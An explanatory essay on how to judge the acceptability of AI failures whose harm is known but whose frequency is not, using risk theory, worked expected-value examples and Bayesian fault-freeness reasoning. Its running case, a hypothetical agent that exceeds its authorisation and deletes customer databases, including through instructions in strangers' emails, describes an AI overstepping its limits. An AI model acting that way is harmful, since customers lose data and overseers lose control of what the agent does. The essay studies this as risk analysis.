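# Accepting a known failure of unknown frequency: acceptable risk and AI systems

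## What it means to know a failure but not its frequency

A known failure of unknown frequency is a failure that people can describe and whose harm they can estimate, although nobody can say with confidence how often it will happen. AI systems have many such failures. For example, a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself to finish a task, can delete a company's database. Someone may even have made an agent do this, and the cost of a lost database is not hard to estimate in dollars. But nobody can tell whether the deletion will happen once in a thousand tasks or once in ten million. A company that wants to use the agent, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, then has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, meaning whether there is good reason to take it given the alternatives.

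*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) splits the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each full answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage, and the risk of a course of action is the set of all such triplets. When a failure is known but its frequency is not, p is missing. This definition developed largely around nuclear power, and risk analysts still use it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The European Union's AI Act, quoted on this point in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati), likewise defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

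For the deleted database, we know the scenario (s) and the consequence (x) but not the likelihood (p). In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick call a set of pairs (s, x) without likelihoods a *hazard*. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a liner. A demonstration that an agent can delete a database therefore establishes a hazard, and anyone who concludes from the demonstration alone that the risk is high or low has assumed a likelihood. Touzet and colleagues similarly complain that AI developers who publish tests of dangerous abilities often present the scores as estimates of risk, when a score is only one input to such an estimate.

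Each scenario in the definition is a category of events. "Pipe break" covers cracks and ruptures of every size, and "deletes a customer's data" covers both an agent that mistypes a folder name and one that follows an attacker's instructions. Anyone who asks how often the failure happens has to say which events they are counting.

### Frequency and probability

People often say that a failure "has no probability" when they mean that nobody has measured its frequency. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish the two. They use *frequency* for the result of repeated trials, such as deletions per task, which is a fact about the world even if the trials are in the future or only imagined. *Probability* is a degree of belief, which depends on what the believer knows. They recall a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach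 in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have called it risky.

One way to give degrees of belief a scale is to imagine a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person feels that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. Someone equally confident that a horse will win a race can give that win the same probability, even though the race will happen only once. On this view, a shortage of data is a poor excuse for refusing to speak of probability, because probability is meant for exactly that situation.

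The two ideas combine into what Kaplan and Garrick call *probability of frequency*. Take a coin that may be bent. One can ask how likely heads is on the next toss, and the answer is a single number. Or one can ask what fraction of the next 10,000 tosses will be heads, and the honest answer is a curve, which spreads belief over all the fractions that might turn out to be right. Write φ for the unknown frequency and p(φ) for the curve. The probability of heads on the next toss is then the average of φ, weighted by belief:

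P(next toss is heads) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

The average can be calculated from the curve, but not the other way around, so the curve holds more information. The triplet for a failure becomes (s, p(φ), x).

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, judged probability of frequency the most useful of the options. A plain frequency suits a situation that repeats and that someone has measured, and a plain probability suits a single event such as a mission to Mars. Probability of frequency suits a situation that repeats but whose rate nobody has yet measured. An AI agent about to start work on a very large number of tasks fits this last case well. A probability curve then takes the place of a single value for p, and "unknown frequency" means that the curve is wide. Kaplan's own example of a wide curve comes from toxicology. If a hundred animals receive a low dose and none falls ill, the experimenter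 can be confident that the true rate of illness is not high, but cannot tell where it lies among the low rates.

### Between measured risk and the unforeseen

Not everyone would agree that such a curve means much. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for chances people can measure and "uncertainty" for chances they cannot. A nearly constant share of champagne bottles bursts, so champagne makers can treat the loss as a cost of production. No one can say which building will burn, but an insurer covering thousands of buildings can turn fire into a fixed cost too. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory, however, is in a situation so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases to count. He will form an estimate, and probably also a feeling about how good the estimate is, but Knight thought it seriously misleading to treat that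 feeling as an objective probability.

The database-deleting agent falls between Knight's two extremes, the factory and the champagne. Its tasks repeat, unlike the factory decision, so someone could in principle count the failures, but nobody has yet done so, as they have for the champagne. Knight allowed for every gradation between the extremes, and he illustrated one intermediate case with an urn of red and black balls that a gambler may look at but not count. The agent is more like an urn from which a few thousand blind draws have all come up red, after which someone who was free to search inside has pulled out a black ball. The search shows that the urn contains black balls, but not how many.

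Besides known outcomes whose probability is uncertain, there are failures that no one has thought of. Knight briefly mentions these as events so unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Kaplan and Garrick added them to the list of scenarios as a separate category, "other", and based its probability on the fact that nothing of the kind has happened so far. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) present a statistical method for this category in AI agents. It gives a developer an upper bound on the probability that the next task will produce a kind of failure not yet seen in testing, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop. They set aside known failures, such as leaked access keys and deleted databases, because they argue that a developer can often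 fix these or plan for their return. The hard cases are those where the fix is partial or unproven, so the failure can still happen but its frequency is unknown.

Philosophers call this middle ground *severe uncertainty*. Zanotti and colleagues use the term for cases where people can foresee the outcomes but not attach probabilities to them, and their main example is general-purpose AI. Anyone can predict that somebody will trick a model that can write code into writing malware, but it is much less clear what probability to give that before the model is in wide use. The more popular label, "known unknown", is best avoided because writers use it in opposite ways. Zanotti and colleagues report it as a name for risks that do have meaningful probabilities, while *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies it to recognised gaps with no comparable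 record.

### Why the frequency is unknown

"Unknown" covers at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

There may simply be too few data. Kaplan and Garrick work through the case of a turbine that sometimes shuts itself down, and they list what an analyst can draw on to estimate how often: general knowledge of the design, the plant's own record, and the record of similar turbines at similar plants. For a new AI model all of these are thin. Its own record begins on the day of release. The record of the previous version belongs to a different model, which may or may not behave alike. As for design knowledge, Touzet and colleagues point out that developers fit a model to data instead of assembling it from parts they understand, and so they have no blueprint from which to predict its behaviour. An engineer can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates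 of its generators, lines and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues observe that a neural network does not come apart in this way. (Safety standards for other machinery draw a related line between parts that wear out at random and faults in the design.)

The rarer a failure is, the less evidence there is of its frequency. Even in a product with very heavy traffic, some failures may be too rare for the developer to detect. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) set its detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT at about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. A failure rarer than that can still matter a great deal if each instance does serious harm.

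Conditions of use may also differ from the tests, and running more of the same tests does not fix that. Testers often pick inputs they expect to cause trouble, which helps them find failures but not estimate how often failures occur, since the share of hard cases in the test does not reflect their share in ordinary work. Evidence from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, supports this and is fairly encouraging. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that a simulation of real use predicted which misbehaviours would become more or less common after release better than a set of challenging prompts did. The simulation's forecasts of the rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, which is close enough for many purposes, but not when the acceptable rate falls within that margin of the forecast. AI is especially prone to this problem because people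 use the same general-purpose model for so many tasks, some of which its developer never anticipated. Li and colleagues' statistical guarantee also assumes a fixed population of tasks in actual use. Their method can correct for tests that sample from a different population, but only if the developer knows how the two differ.

The rate may also change. Suppose a developer measures it perfectly in March. By June the developer has retrained the model, and users who have come to trust the agent are giving it bigger jobs with wider permissions. Attackers may have found the input that triggers the failure and shared it, in which case an input that was one in a million is no longer rare. Wisakanto and colleagues describe this as a "time-varying failure surface" and conclude that the usual calculation of mean time between failures is not enough for AI. The problem is more than an outdated number,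 because a frequency requires a group of similar cases. If the March and June tasks are not alike, Knight's objection to the factory owner's arithmetic applies to the agent too.

### An example with numbers

In a hypothetical case, a company has an AI agent that earns $5 of benefit per task. An outside tester has shown once that this version of the agent can exceed its authorisation and delete a customer's data, a loss of $50,000. The tester used particular inputs, and nobody knows how rare such inputs are in ordinary work. The agent has also passed 3,000 representative test runs without deleting anything it should not. Representative here means that the test tasks were like those customers bring, in the same proportions. The company plans to run the agent on 1,000,000 tasks.

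Let f be the frequency of the failure, in deletions per task. The expected net benefit of a task is then 5 − 50,000f dollars. It is zero when

f = 5 / 50,000 = 1 / 10,000

and this is the break-even frequency. Over the whole million tasks the benefit is $5 million, and a hundred deletions use it up.

| Frequency of deletion | Expected deletions in 1,000,000 tasks | Expected loss | Expected net result |
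|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $50,000 | +$4,950,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $500,000 | +$4,500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $5,000,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $50,000,000 | −$45,000,000 |

The gain can never exceed $5 million, however safe the agent is, while a failure rate only ten times the break-even rate would result in a loss of $45 million. The clean test record does not show which of these rows is correct, because an agent that failed at exactly the break-even rate would still complete 3,000 runs without a deletion about 75% of the time.

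The sum treats every deletion as equally costly and counts a dollar the same whether the company gains it or the customer loses it. It also compares running the agent only with not running it. Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to that comparison, because they held that a risk is acceptable only as part of the best option available. If a $1,000 backup system would make deletions harmless, running the agent without one is a mistake even at a frequency of 1 in 100,000. When the frequency is below break-even, the agent does more good than harm on average, but the risk may still be unacceptable.

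They also disliked multiplying probability by damage and calling the product "the risk", and the example shows why. One analyst might be certain that the frequency is 1 in 10,000. Another might see a 90% chance that the failure practically never occurs in ordinary use and a 10% chance that it occurs once in 1,000 tasks. The second analyst's average is also 1 in 10,000, so the two should bet alike on the next task. This fits Knight's remark that in a single isolated case it makes no practical difference whether an uncertainty is measurable. Over a million tasks, however, the first analyst expects about a hundred deletions and a result near zero. The second sees a 90% chance of gaining $5 million and a 10% chance of losing $45 million, and she knows that she will very likely learn which to expect from the first few thousand tasks.

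## The argument that an unknown frequency rules out acceptance

Both analysts put figures on the frequency, though one of them spread her belief over two possibilities. A sceptical regulator might say that neither had any right to a figure, and that without one nobody can call the risk acceptable. In steps, the argument is:

1. To judge a risk acceptable is to find that its size is within a limit.
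2. The size of a risk depends on its probability.
3. For a known failure of unknown frequency, no probability is available.
4. So nobody can judge a known failure of unknown frequency acceptable.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) supports the premises. It describes the usual procedure in risk management standards, in which an organisation sets its criteria in advance, estimates the risk, and checks whether the estimate exceeds what the criteria allow. The safety standard the paper relies on most, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The paper reports that the historical data for an estimate do not exist for some AI failures, such as loss of control over a system.

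If accepting a risk requires an estimate below the limit, rejecting it requires an estimate above the limit, and a missing probability rules out both. The argument therefore shows only that nobody can judge the risk acceptable or unacceptable. To conclude that nobody may run it, the regulator needs the further premise that people may run only risks they have judged acceptable. The standard procedure doesn't cover a risk whose size nobody knows. It allows the product to go on sale if the risk passes, and requires the maker to reduce the risk and assess it again if it fails.

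### Accepting options rather than risks

Premise 1 treats acceptance as a matter of checking a risk against a fixed limit. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, explains that such limits would give designers a clear target and let a regulator settle the value questions once, leaving technical staff to check compliance mechanically. But no one had found a satisfactory way to set them. In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) had called decisions about acceptable risk the weak or missing link in the management of many technological hazards.

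Fischhoff explains that people choose between courses of action, some of which include risks, rather than accepting risks in isolation. Someone who decides to drive home accepts the risk of driving because of what the trip is worth to her. She might take a bigger risk by overtaking a slow car if she had enough to gain, or a smaller one by waiting until well after the bars close if she didn't much mind the wait. Fischhoff suggests that it might be best to avoid the term "acceptable level of risk".

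The US Environmental Protection Agency ran into the same difficulty after a court ruling on vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical. The agency read the ruling as requiring it to determine an acceptable risk for sources of pollution. It surveyed the risks that Americans face and the limits that other bodies had set, and could not identify any level acceptable in all cases. The considerations it listed included whether people had taken on the risk voluntarily, whether the harm was reversible, and what the alternatives offered. A fixed limit does not vary with any of these. For example, a limit of a one-in-a-million chance of death for anyone living at a plant's boundary applies equally to a worker who chose a cheap house near the gate and a child whose parents could not afford to move away.

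Whether the same unknown frequency of deletion is acceptable can therefore depend on the alternatives. Suppose a company has to finish a job tonight, and the only other tool is an older agent with the same flaw and several more. The newer agent is the better choice whatever the frequency is. But if the $1,000 backup system is also available, running the agent without it is a mistake, although the frequency of deletion is the same. Risk managers already make such comparisons. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if introducing it comes with an equal or greater reduction of risk elsewhere.

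The best reply is that leaving the agent unused is nearly always an option, and the frequency matters when comparing the agent with that option. In the example with numbers, using the agent is better than not using it only if it deletes data less than once in 10,000 tasks. The frequency also matters under Fischhoff's own definition. He calls a technology acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society, and nobody can establish that without some idea of how large the risks are. So premise 1 is wrong if it means a fixed limit, but the argument can use the break-even frequency instead whenever not using the system is a serious option.

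### Capping the harm

Premise 2 is true, but it matters less than it seems to, because people can know that a quantity is below a limit without knowing the quantity. If the harm from each failure has a ceiling, even the worst possible frequency may be tolerable. Let c be the most, in dollars, that one deletion can cost. The expected net benefit of a task is then at least 5 − cf dollars, which is at least 5 − c because f cannot exceed 1. If the company arranges its systems so that restoring deleted data never costs more than $4, it gains at least $1 per task even if the agent deletes something every time.

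A looser cap also helps. If it reduces the loss from $50,000 to $500, the break-even frequency rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The agent's 3,000 clean test runs were weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000, but an agent that failed once in 100 tasks would have less than one chance in a trillion of completing 3,000 independent runs without a deletion.

The company could also cap the total by switching the agent off for good after the first deletion. The loss is then at most $50,000, whatever the failure's frequency, provided that somebody notices immediately and only one copy is running. If a thousand copies each delete a database before anyone notices, the loss is $50 million.

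But caps fail too, and perhaps nobody knows how often. An agent with an administrator's permissions might delete the backup along with the database, so the relevant frequency is how often both are lost together. How serious this is depends on the kind of cap. Ziosi and colleagues describe a ranking used in safety-critical industries that puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. The assumption is that protection built into the product itself will probably stay effective. By that standard, giving an agent no access to the backup server is better than instructing it to leave the backups alone. For some failures, nobody has a good cap. A company can limit what an agent is able to delete, but it has little control over what someone does with dangerous instructions once a chatbot has supplied them.

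### Whether a probability is always available

Premise 3 conflicts with Kaplan and Garrick's use of "probability" to mean a degree of belief, since people can always form a degree of belief. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes this as the Bayesian ideal, in which every statement about the world should have a definite probability.

Hansson replies that the ideal doesn't suit people, whose powers of thought are limited. To get anything done, they have to treat many uncertain beliefs as true for the time being. An engineer working on one part of a design assumes that the other parts are reliable, and questions that assumption later. Whether it is reasonable to do this depends on the stakes. Someone who has opened a revolver and found it empty may say that he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, he can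 reasonably say no, because he now has far more to lose if he is wrong, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

A company's sincere estimate of 1 in a million is "available" in that somebody believes it, but it may not justify exposing a customer who would have said 1 in 1,000. The two may have the same evidence and reason correctly, yet still fall on opposite sides of the break-even frequency. Hansson also points out that for non-experts, most of the risk may come from the possibility that the experts are wrong. Suppose an expert says 1 in a million, and a customer thinks there is a 1% chance that the expert is wrong and the true frequency is 1 in 1,000. Her average is about 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the expert's possible error. A better version of premise 3 would therefore be that no probability is available that the people at risk would have good reason to share. This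 version is often true of AI systems.

However, the argument cannot mean that acceptance requires an exactly known probability. Hansson observes that, strictly speaking, only textbook cases such as fair dice and coins meet that standard, so nearly every decision would fail it. In his example, a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%, but the five extra cases are too few to distinguish from chance. By his rule of thumb, even the most sensitive studies may miss an increase of 1 in 100 in a person's lifetime risk of dying from a common disease. People usually propose limits of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million for such risks. Anyone who approves a chemical under one of those limits must rely on something other than an observed frequency.

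A probability can also be partly known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that decision theorists sometimes express such a probability as an interval. If everyone can agree on a range that lies wholly below break-even, the company knows enough to accept the risk, even though it cannot state the frequency. The argument still applies when the range extends to both sides of break-even.

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, makes a stronger claim, that the harms of some AI systems have an incalculable probability and that it makes little sense to call them risks. Fry's example is ChaosGPT, an agent that a developer built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and told to destroy humanity. It researched nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but did not succeed. However, Fry has in mind cases where both the harm and its probability are unknown. When people can describe a harm,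 they can test for it, limit it and start counting how often it happens, so "incalculable" is too strong for most known failures.

### The harms of holding back

The argument still applies after these objections to the example agent, which has 3,000 clean runs and no cap on its $50,000 deletions. But it applies equally to the decision not to use the agent. People would then have to do the work, and people delete databases too. Some work would not get done, possibly including a security repair that would have kept an attacker out. The company can describe these harms and estimate their cost, but it may never have counted how often they happen. By the same three premises, nobody can judge the risk of going without the agent acceptable either. The company must either use the agent or go without it, so the argument as it stands gives it no reason to prefer going without.

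Someone who only adds up harms will conclude that the two choices are symmetrical, because a customer who loses her data to a tired administrator is no better off than one who loses it to an agent. Others will ask who imposes the risk on whom. Governments can face moral and factual questions at once. In decisions that van de Poel (2025) discusses, nobody knew the exact effects on the economy and mental health, and it was also unclear whether governments should aim at the greatest good for the greatest number or take individual rights into account.

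Hansson thinks that the second kind of question matters. He argues that people take risks, run them or impose them on others, and that it makes a moral difference whether someone who hopes to earn a fortune risks his own life or another person's. In his view, everyone has a *prima facie* right, one that holds unless something overrides it, not to be exposed to a risk of harm by other people's actions. On this view, the company that releases the agent has the burden of justifying the risk, whereas a company that holds it back usually leaves people with the risks they already had.

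Fischhoff would let the burden of proof depend on an analysis of the technology. If the analysis shows that some people get a bad trade-off, the makers have to improve the technology or explain why they deserve special treatment. If the technology passes, its opponents have to explain why it should meet a stricter standard. When the frequency of a failure is unknown, the analysis may be inconclusive, and then it is unclear which side bears the burden. Hansson notes that scientists put the burden on whoever claims that a new phenomenon exists, which keeps them from wasting effort on false leads. But he thinks it would be irrational, and hard to defend morally, for a decision maker to ignore every sign of danger that falls short of scientific proof. The precautionary principle rests on a similar idea. A demonstration that the agent can delete a customer's data is much more than a preliminary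 sign that this can happen.

The answer seems to depend on who would bear the harms. If the company runs the agent on its own files, it would bear both the harm from deletions and the harm from not having an agent, so it has no special reason to fear one unknown frequency more than the other. If the company collects the $5 while a customer stands to lose her data, it owes her a justification. A regulator who bans the agent also owes a justification to customers who know about the failure and want the agent anyway. None of them has to give a frequency to justify what they do. The company could instead offer to cap its customer's losses or share the benefit with her.

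### Hansson's criterion

In his own account of what would justify exposing someone to a risk, Hansson starts with the rule that a risk is acceptable if the benefit outweighs it, then revises the rule each time it gives the wrong result. Most risk analysts reason by this first rule, but it would let a factory in Sweden endanger its neighbours' health so long as Swedes as a whole gained more than the neighbours lost. Requiring that the benefit go to the person at risk would protect the neighbours, but it would also rule out road traffic, because people gain nothing from the driving of strangers who might run them over.

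Drivers can answer that everyone else may drive too, so Hansson next allows people to impose the same risk on each other in return for the same kind of benefit. This rule is still too narrow, because someone may live near a factory whose product she never uses, and use a product from a distant factory whose neighbours never use it. To cover such exchanges, the rule has to depend on whether a whole social system of risk-taking works to her advantage. But a society could satisfy that rule by giving all the dangerous work to a lower class whose members were only marginally better off than they would be outside society. Hansson's final criterion is therefore that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

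Hansson uses a gas leak to show how far a rational decision can depart from counting expected deaths. A repairman can fix the leak, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Letting the gas out instead would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he does not. Hansson holds that a rational decision maker may still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair. Many people will find that hard to accept when refusing means ten expected deaths. But every probability in the example is given, so they do not disagree with Hansson about the size of the risk. If Hansson is right, premise 1 leaves something out even when the frequency is known exactly.

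Under this criterion, the company with the agent would have to show that its customer is better off and gets a fair share of the gains. If the agent saves her $2 a task and a deletion costs her $50,000, she is better off only if it deletes her data less than once in 25,000 tasks, and the company doesn't know the frequency. But it can solve that problem by promising to pay her $50,000 for each deletion. If it can keep the promise, she is better off at any frequency, and the company that chose to run the agent bears the uncertainty.

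Fischhoff notes that cost-benefit analysts often require less than this. They count an action as acceptable if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. The losers may prefer to be paid every time rather than trust that they will win on other occasions. Compensation also has limits. No payment makes up for a death, and if the agent turned out to fail once in 1,000 tasks, the company would owe $50 million, which it might not have.

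Hansson calls his criterion preliminary. It leaves open what counts as one system and who decides whether the system is fair. On the second question, Fry argues that officials who classify AI risks for regulation are influenced by their own position in society and can overlook harms to marginalised groups. Other accounts based on rights are no more developed. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that work on which risks are acceptable, given people's rights, has not got beyond philosophical sketches. Hansson reports the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection to saying that the right lapses when the probability of harm is small enough. Nozick objects that people who think stealing even a penny violates someone's rights have no principled way to set such a threshold. Even if they set one, nobody could tell whether a failure of unknown frequency fell below it.

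### Consent without a frequency

The company might avoid these difficulties by asking the customer to agree to the risk. It cannot tell her the frequency, but it can tell her about the tester's demonstration, the damage a deletion would do and the limits of the clean test record, so that she knows as much as the company does. She would then be agreeing to a gamble without knowing the odds, though she would know what she could lose, much as Knight's manufacturer did when he enlarged his factory with his own money. There seems to be no reason why an adult cannot agree to such a gamble.

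A customer's consent would not count for much if the company withheld relevant information or if she had no realistic way to refuse. The company also has to ask her again when the facts change. If she agreed while the frequency was unknown, and the company then discovers that it is 1 in 1,000, she has not agreed to that rate. She also cannot agree on behalf of others. A clinic can accept the risk of losing its own accounts, but its patients may know nothing about the agent that handles their medical records.

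Fischhoff concludes that it is not viable to ask everyone whether they are satisfied with how a technology affects them. Many technologies affect vast numbers of people, and getting an informed judgement about risks and benefits from each person takes intensive interviewing. He thinks a regulator can learn, at most, what trade-offs most people would accept if they understood them. He does not trust risk professionals to guess the answer, because they disagree about what the public wants and have little regular contact with the public.

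Hansson's more basic objection is that a strict consent requirement would create "a society of stalemates". If each person could veto any risk that others impose on her, anyone could stop everyone else in town from driving, and neighbours could forbid each other to heat their houses with coal. Refusing a technology can carry risks too, so people could also veto the refusal, and the requirement would then forbid both running the agent and going without it.

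A less demanding test is hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this works either. In the debate after John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, philosophers and economists could not find one rule for choosing under uncertainty that everyone in such a situation would adopt. The same disagreement arises when a failure's frequency is unknown. A cautious person will judge an agent by the worst frequency that the tests leave open, and a bolder person by the average of the frequencies she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, so one may accept an agent that the other rejects. Consent can justify the risk to a well-informed customer who is free to refuse, but not to patients whom nobody has asked. The company would have to show those patients that the arrangement is fair and leaves them better off.

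## What changes once a failure is known to be possible

After the outside tester made the agent delete a customer's data, nobody knew how often it would do so, just as nobody had known before. But most people would judge the company more harshly for running the agent after the demonstration than before it. Hansson notes that risk combines knowledge with ignorance, since people must know something about an uncertain outcome before it counts as a risk to them. A demonstration adds to that knowledge, so it can change both how likely the company should think a deletion is and what others can fairly expect the company to do about it.

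### Degrees of knowledge

In the weakest sense, a failure is possible if people can conceive of it. For example, somebody in a planning meeting says that the agent might delete a database, and nobody can think of a reason why it couldn't. That is enough to justify an hour's investigation or a test, but it is almost no evidence of how often the failure would happen, because people can conceive of nearly anything.

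An engineer who knows how a failure could happen is better placed to prevent it. Suppose an AI agent reads incoming email, cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's, and has permission to delete files. A stranger could then destroy data by sending it a message. An engineer who has worked this out knows which conditions the failure needs and which of them to remove. She may still not know whether those conditions ever occur together, and she may have overlooked something that would prevent the failure.

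Once a tester has produced the failure, the company can no longer claim that its agent is incapable of it, though it can still claim that no customer will ever type what the tester typed. If the tester used an earlier version or another company's agent, the result is weaker evidence about this agent and is mostly evidence that the mechanism behind the failure is real.

When a failure happens in use, its frequency must be above zero and can be estimated from the number of tasks run. If the agent deleted data once in its first 100,000 tasks, and the tasks were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the frequency runs from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. The whole interval is below the break-even frequency of 1 in 10,000. The company would then be more certain that its agent can delete data, but would also have better grounds for using it than it had after the tester's demonstration.

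A database may disappear before anyone has thought of how that could happen. The company can then count the failure but doesn't know what to block. A failure that does no harm can also mislead people about the danger. NASA had seen damaged seals from several shuttle flights before a seal failure destroyed Challenger.

### Software that may have no fault

How much a demonstration should change a company's estimate depends on whether the company had reason to think the fault might be absent. Software reliability researchers have worked out the mathematics. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, trace their work to Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two separate reactor shutdown systems. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the system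 was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and an assessor might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call a system of the second kind "possibly perfect". Perfect here means only that the system will never fail in any way that matters for safety, however long it runs. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define perfection relative to a particular operating environment. An assessor can never be certain of perfection, but can assign it a probability.

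Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show why the probability that a system has no faults is useful. Suppose a system will face 10,000 demands over its life. To be 90% sure that it will handle them all without an accident, engineers would have to show that it fails no more than about once in 100,000 demands. A 90% probability that it has no faults gives at least the same assurance, even over 10 million demands.

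Clean test runs then raise the probability that the fault is absent. Let P be the probability of no fault before testing, q the failure rate if there is a fault, and n the number of clean runs. By Bayes's rule,

P(fault present, given n clean runs) = (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Suppose that before the demonstration the company was 90% confident that its agent had no fault that would make it delete data, and thought that the fault, if present, would cause a deletion once in 1,000 tasks. An agent with the fault would complete 3,000 runs without a deletion only about 5% of the time, so after 3,000 such runs the probability of the fault falls from 10% to about 0.55%. The expected rate of deletion is then 0.55% of 1 in 1,000, or about 5.5 in a million. This is below the break-even rate of 100 in a million, so the agent looks worth using.

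Now the tester shows that the fault exists. P becomes zero, so the formula gives the fault a probability of 1, however many clean runs there were. The expected rate returns to the assumed 1 in 1,000, which is ten times break-even and about 180 times the previous estimate. The clean runs had been reassuring because they suggested there was no fault, but they had not shown that the fault would be rare if it existed.

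These results depend on the assumed rate to very different extents:

| Assumed rate if the fault is present | Expected deletions per million tasks, 90% prior of no fault | Expected deletions per million tasks, fault known to be present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.5 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 2,900 | 13 | 345 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.6 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 |

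As long as the fault might be absent, the expected rate never rises above about 13 in a million. If the assumed rate is high, the clean runs almost rule the fault out, and if it is low, the fault does little damage, so the worst case is in between. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading belief over many possible rates cannot give a worse prediction than the worst single rate, so the company can rely on this ceiling without knowing anything about q. With a 50% prior, the ceiling is about 93 in a million, barely under break-even. When the fault is known to be present, there is no ceiling, and the last column is just the rate the company assumed.

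That column is also too rigid, because it treats the rate as certain. Somebody certain that the rate is 1 in 1,000 would not revise it after 3,000 clean runs, although a record with only a 5% chance of occurring should make her doubt her assumption. If she instead knows the fault is present and initially thinks rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million equally likely, the clean runs reduce the probability of the higher rate to just under 5%. She should then expect about 48 deletions per million tasks, roughly half of break-even. If she was initially 90% sure of the higher rate, she should expect about 310. The demonstration therefore makes the agent look worse in every case, but whether it makes the agent unacceptable depends on how often the company has reason to believe the fault would cause deletions.

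Strigini and Povyakalo warn against treating all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely if the fault is present, which a company might do to avoid taking a view. This assumption looks pessimistic because a faulty system would fail half the time on average, but a few clean runs are then enough to dismiss most of the high rates. With the 90% prior and 3,000 clean runs, it would give an expected failure rate of about 1 in 80 million, around a thousand times lower than the worst case.

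They accept that a single failure wipes out the confidence built up over a long clean record, and think it should. When a product with a reputation for being faultless fails, its makers normally withdraw it, find the fault and repair it. The repaired version is a new product, so assessors have to start again with a new prior. The makers may also be able to show that the design was not to blame, or that the fault is rare enough to accept. An AI developer can retrain its agent until the tester's inputs no longer cause a deletion, but without a blueprint of the model it is hard to tell whether retraining has removed the fault or only stopped those inputs from triggering it.

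One reason not to apply the calculation to the agent too confidently is that a demonstration may not bring P all the way to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo count something as a fault only if it would cause failures in the intended context of use. If customers never supply anything like the tester's inputs, the frequency in use may still be zero. That is a reasonable hope for an agent that only the company's own staff can instruct, but not for one that reads email from strangers, because an attacker can look for the same inputs.

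The 90% prior was also generous. Littlewood and Rushby consider perfection possible only for extremely simple systems. Strigini and Povyakalo would base confidence in it on a series of similar products that proved fault-free, or on checks known to catch a high share of faults. Probably no developer of AI agents could offer either. If the company had put the chance of a faultless agent at only 10%, the expected rate after the clean runs would already have been about 310 in a million, three times the break-even rate, before the tester did anything. Such a company would learn much less from the demonstration, and its mistake would have been its earlier confidence in the agent. The theory also needed testing on ordinary software. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed experiments to check whether confidence in fault-freeness leads to sound predictions.

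### Judging a risk without its frequency

All of this assumes that the size of a risk depends on probability. Some philosophers disagree, and if they are right, the company might be able to judge the agent without estimating a frequency. Pritchard (2015), in *Risk*, offers a modal account, on which a risk is high if a small change in the world would be enough to cause the harm.

Pritchard's main example is a pair of bombs, each hidden in a populated area. The first goes off if six specific numbers come up in the national lottery, at odds of about 14 million to one. The second goes off only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen chooses to speak a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the two bombs are equally likely to go off. He thinks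 the first is clearly riskier, because it would explode if a few coloured balls fell differently, whereas a great deal would have to change for the Queen to speak Polish in her speech.

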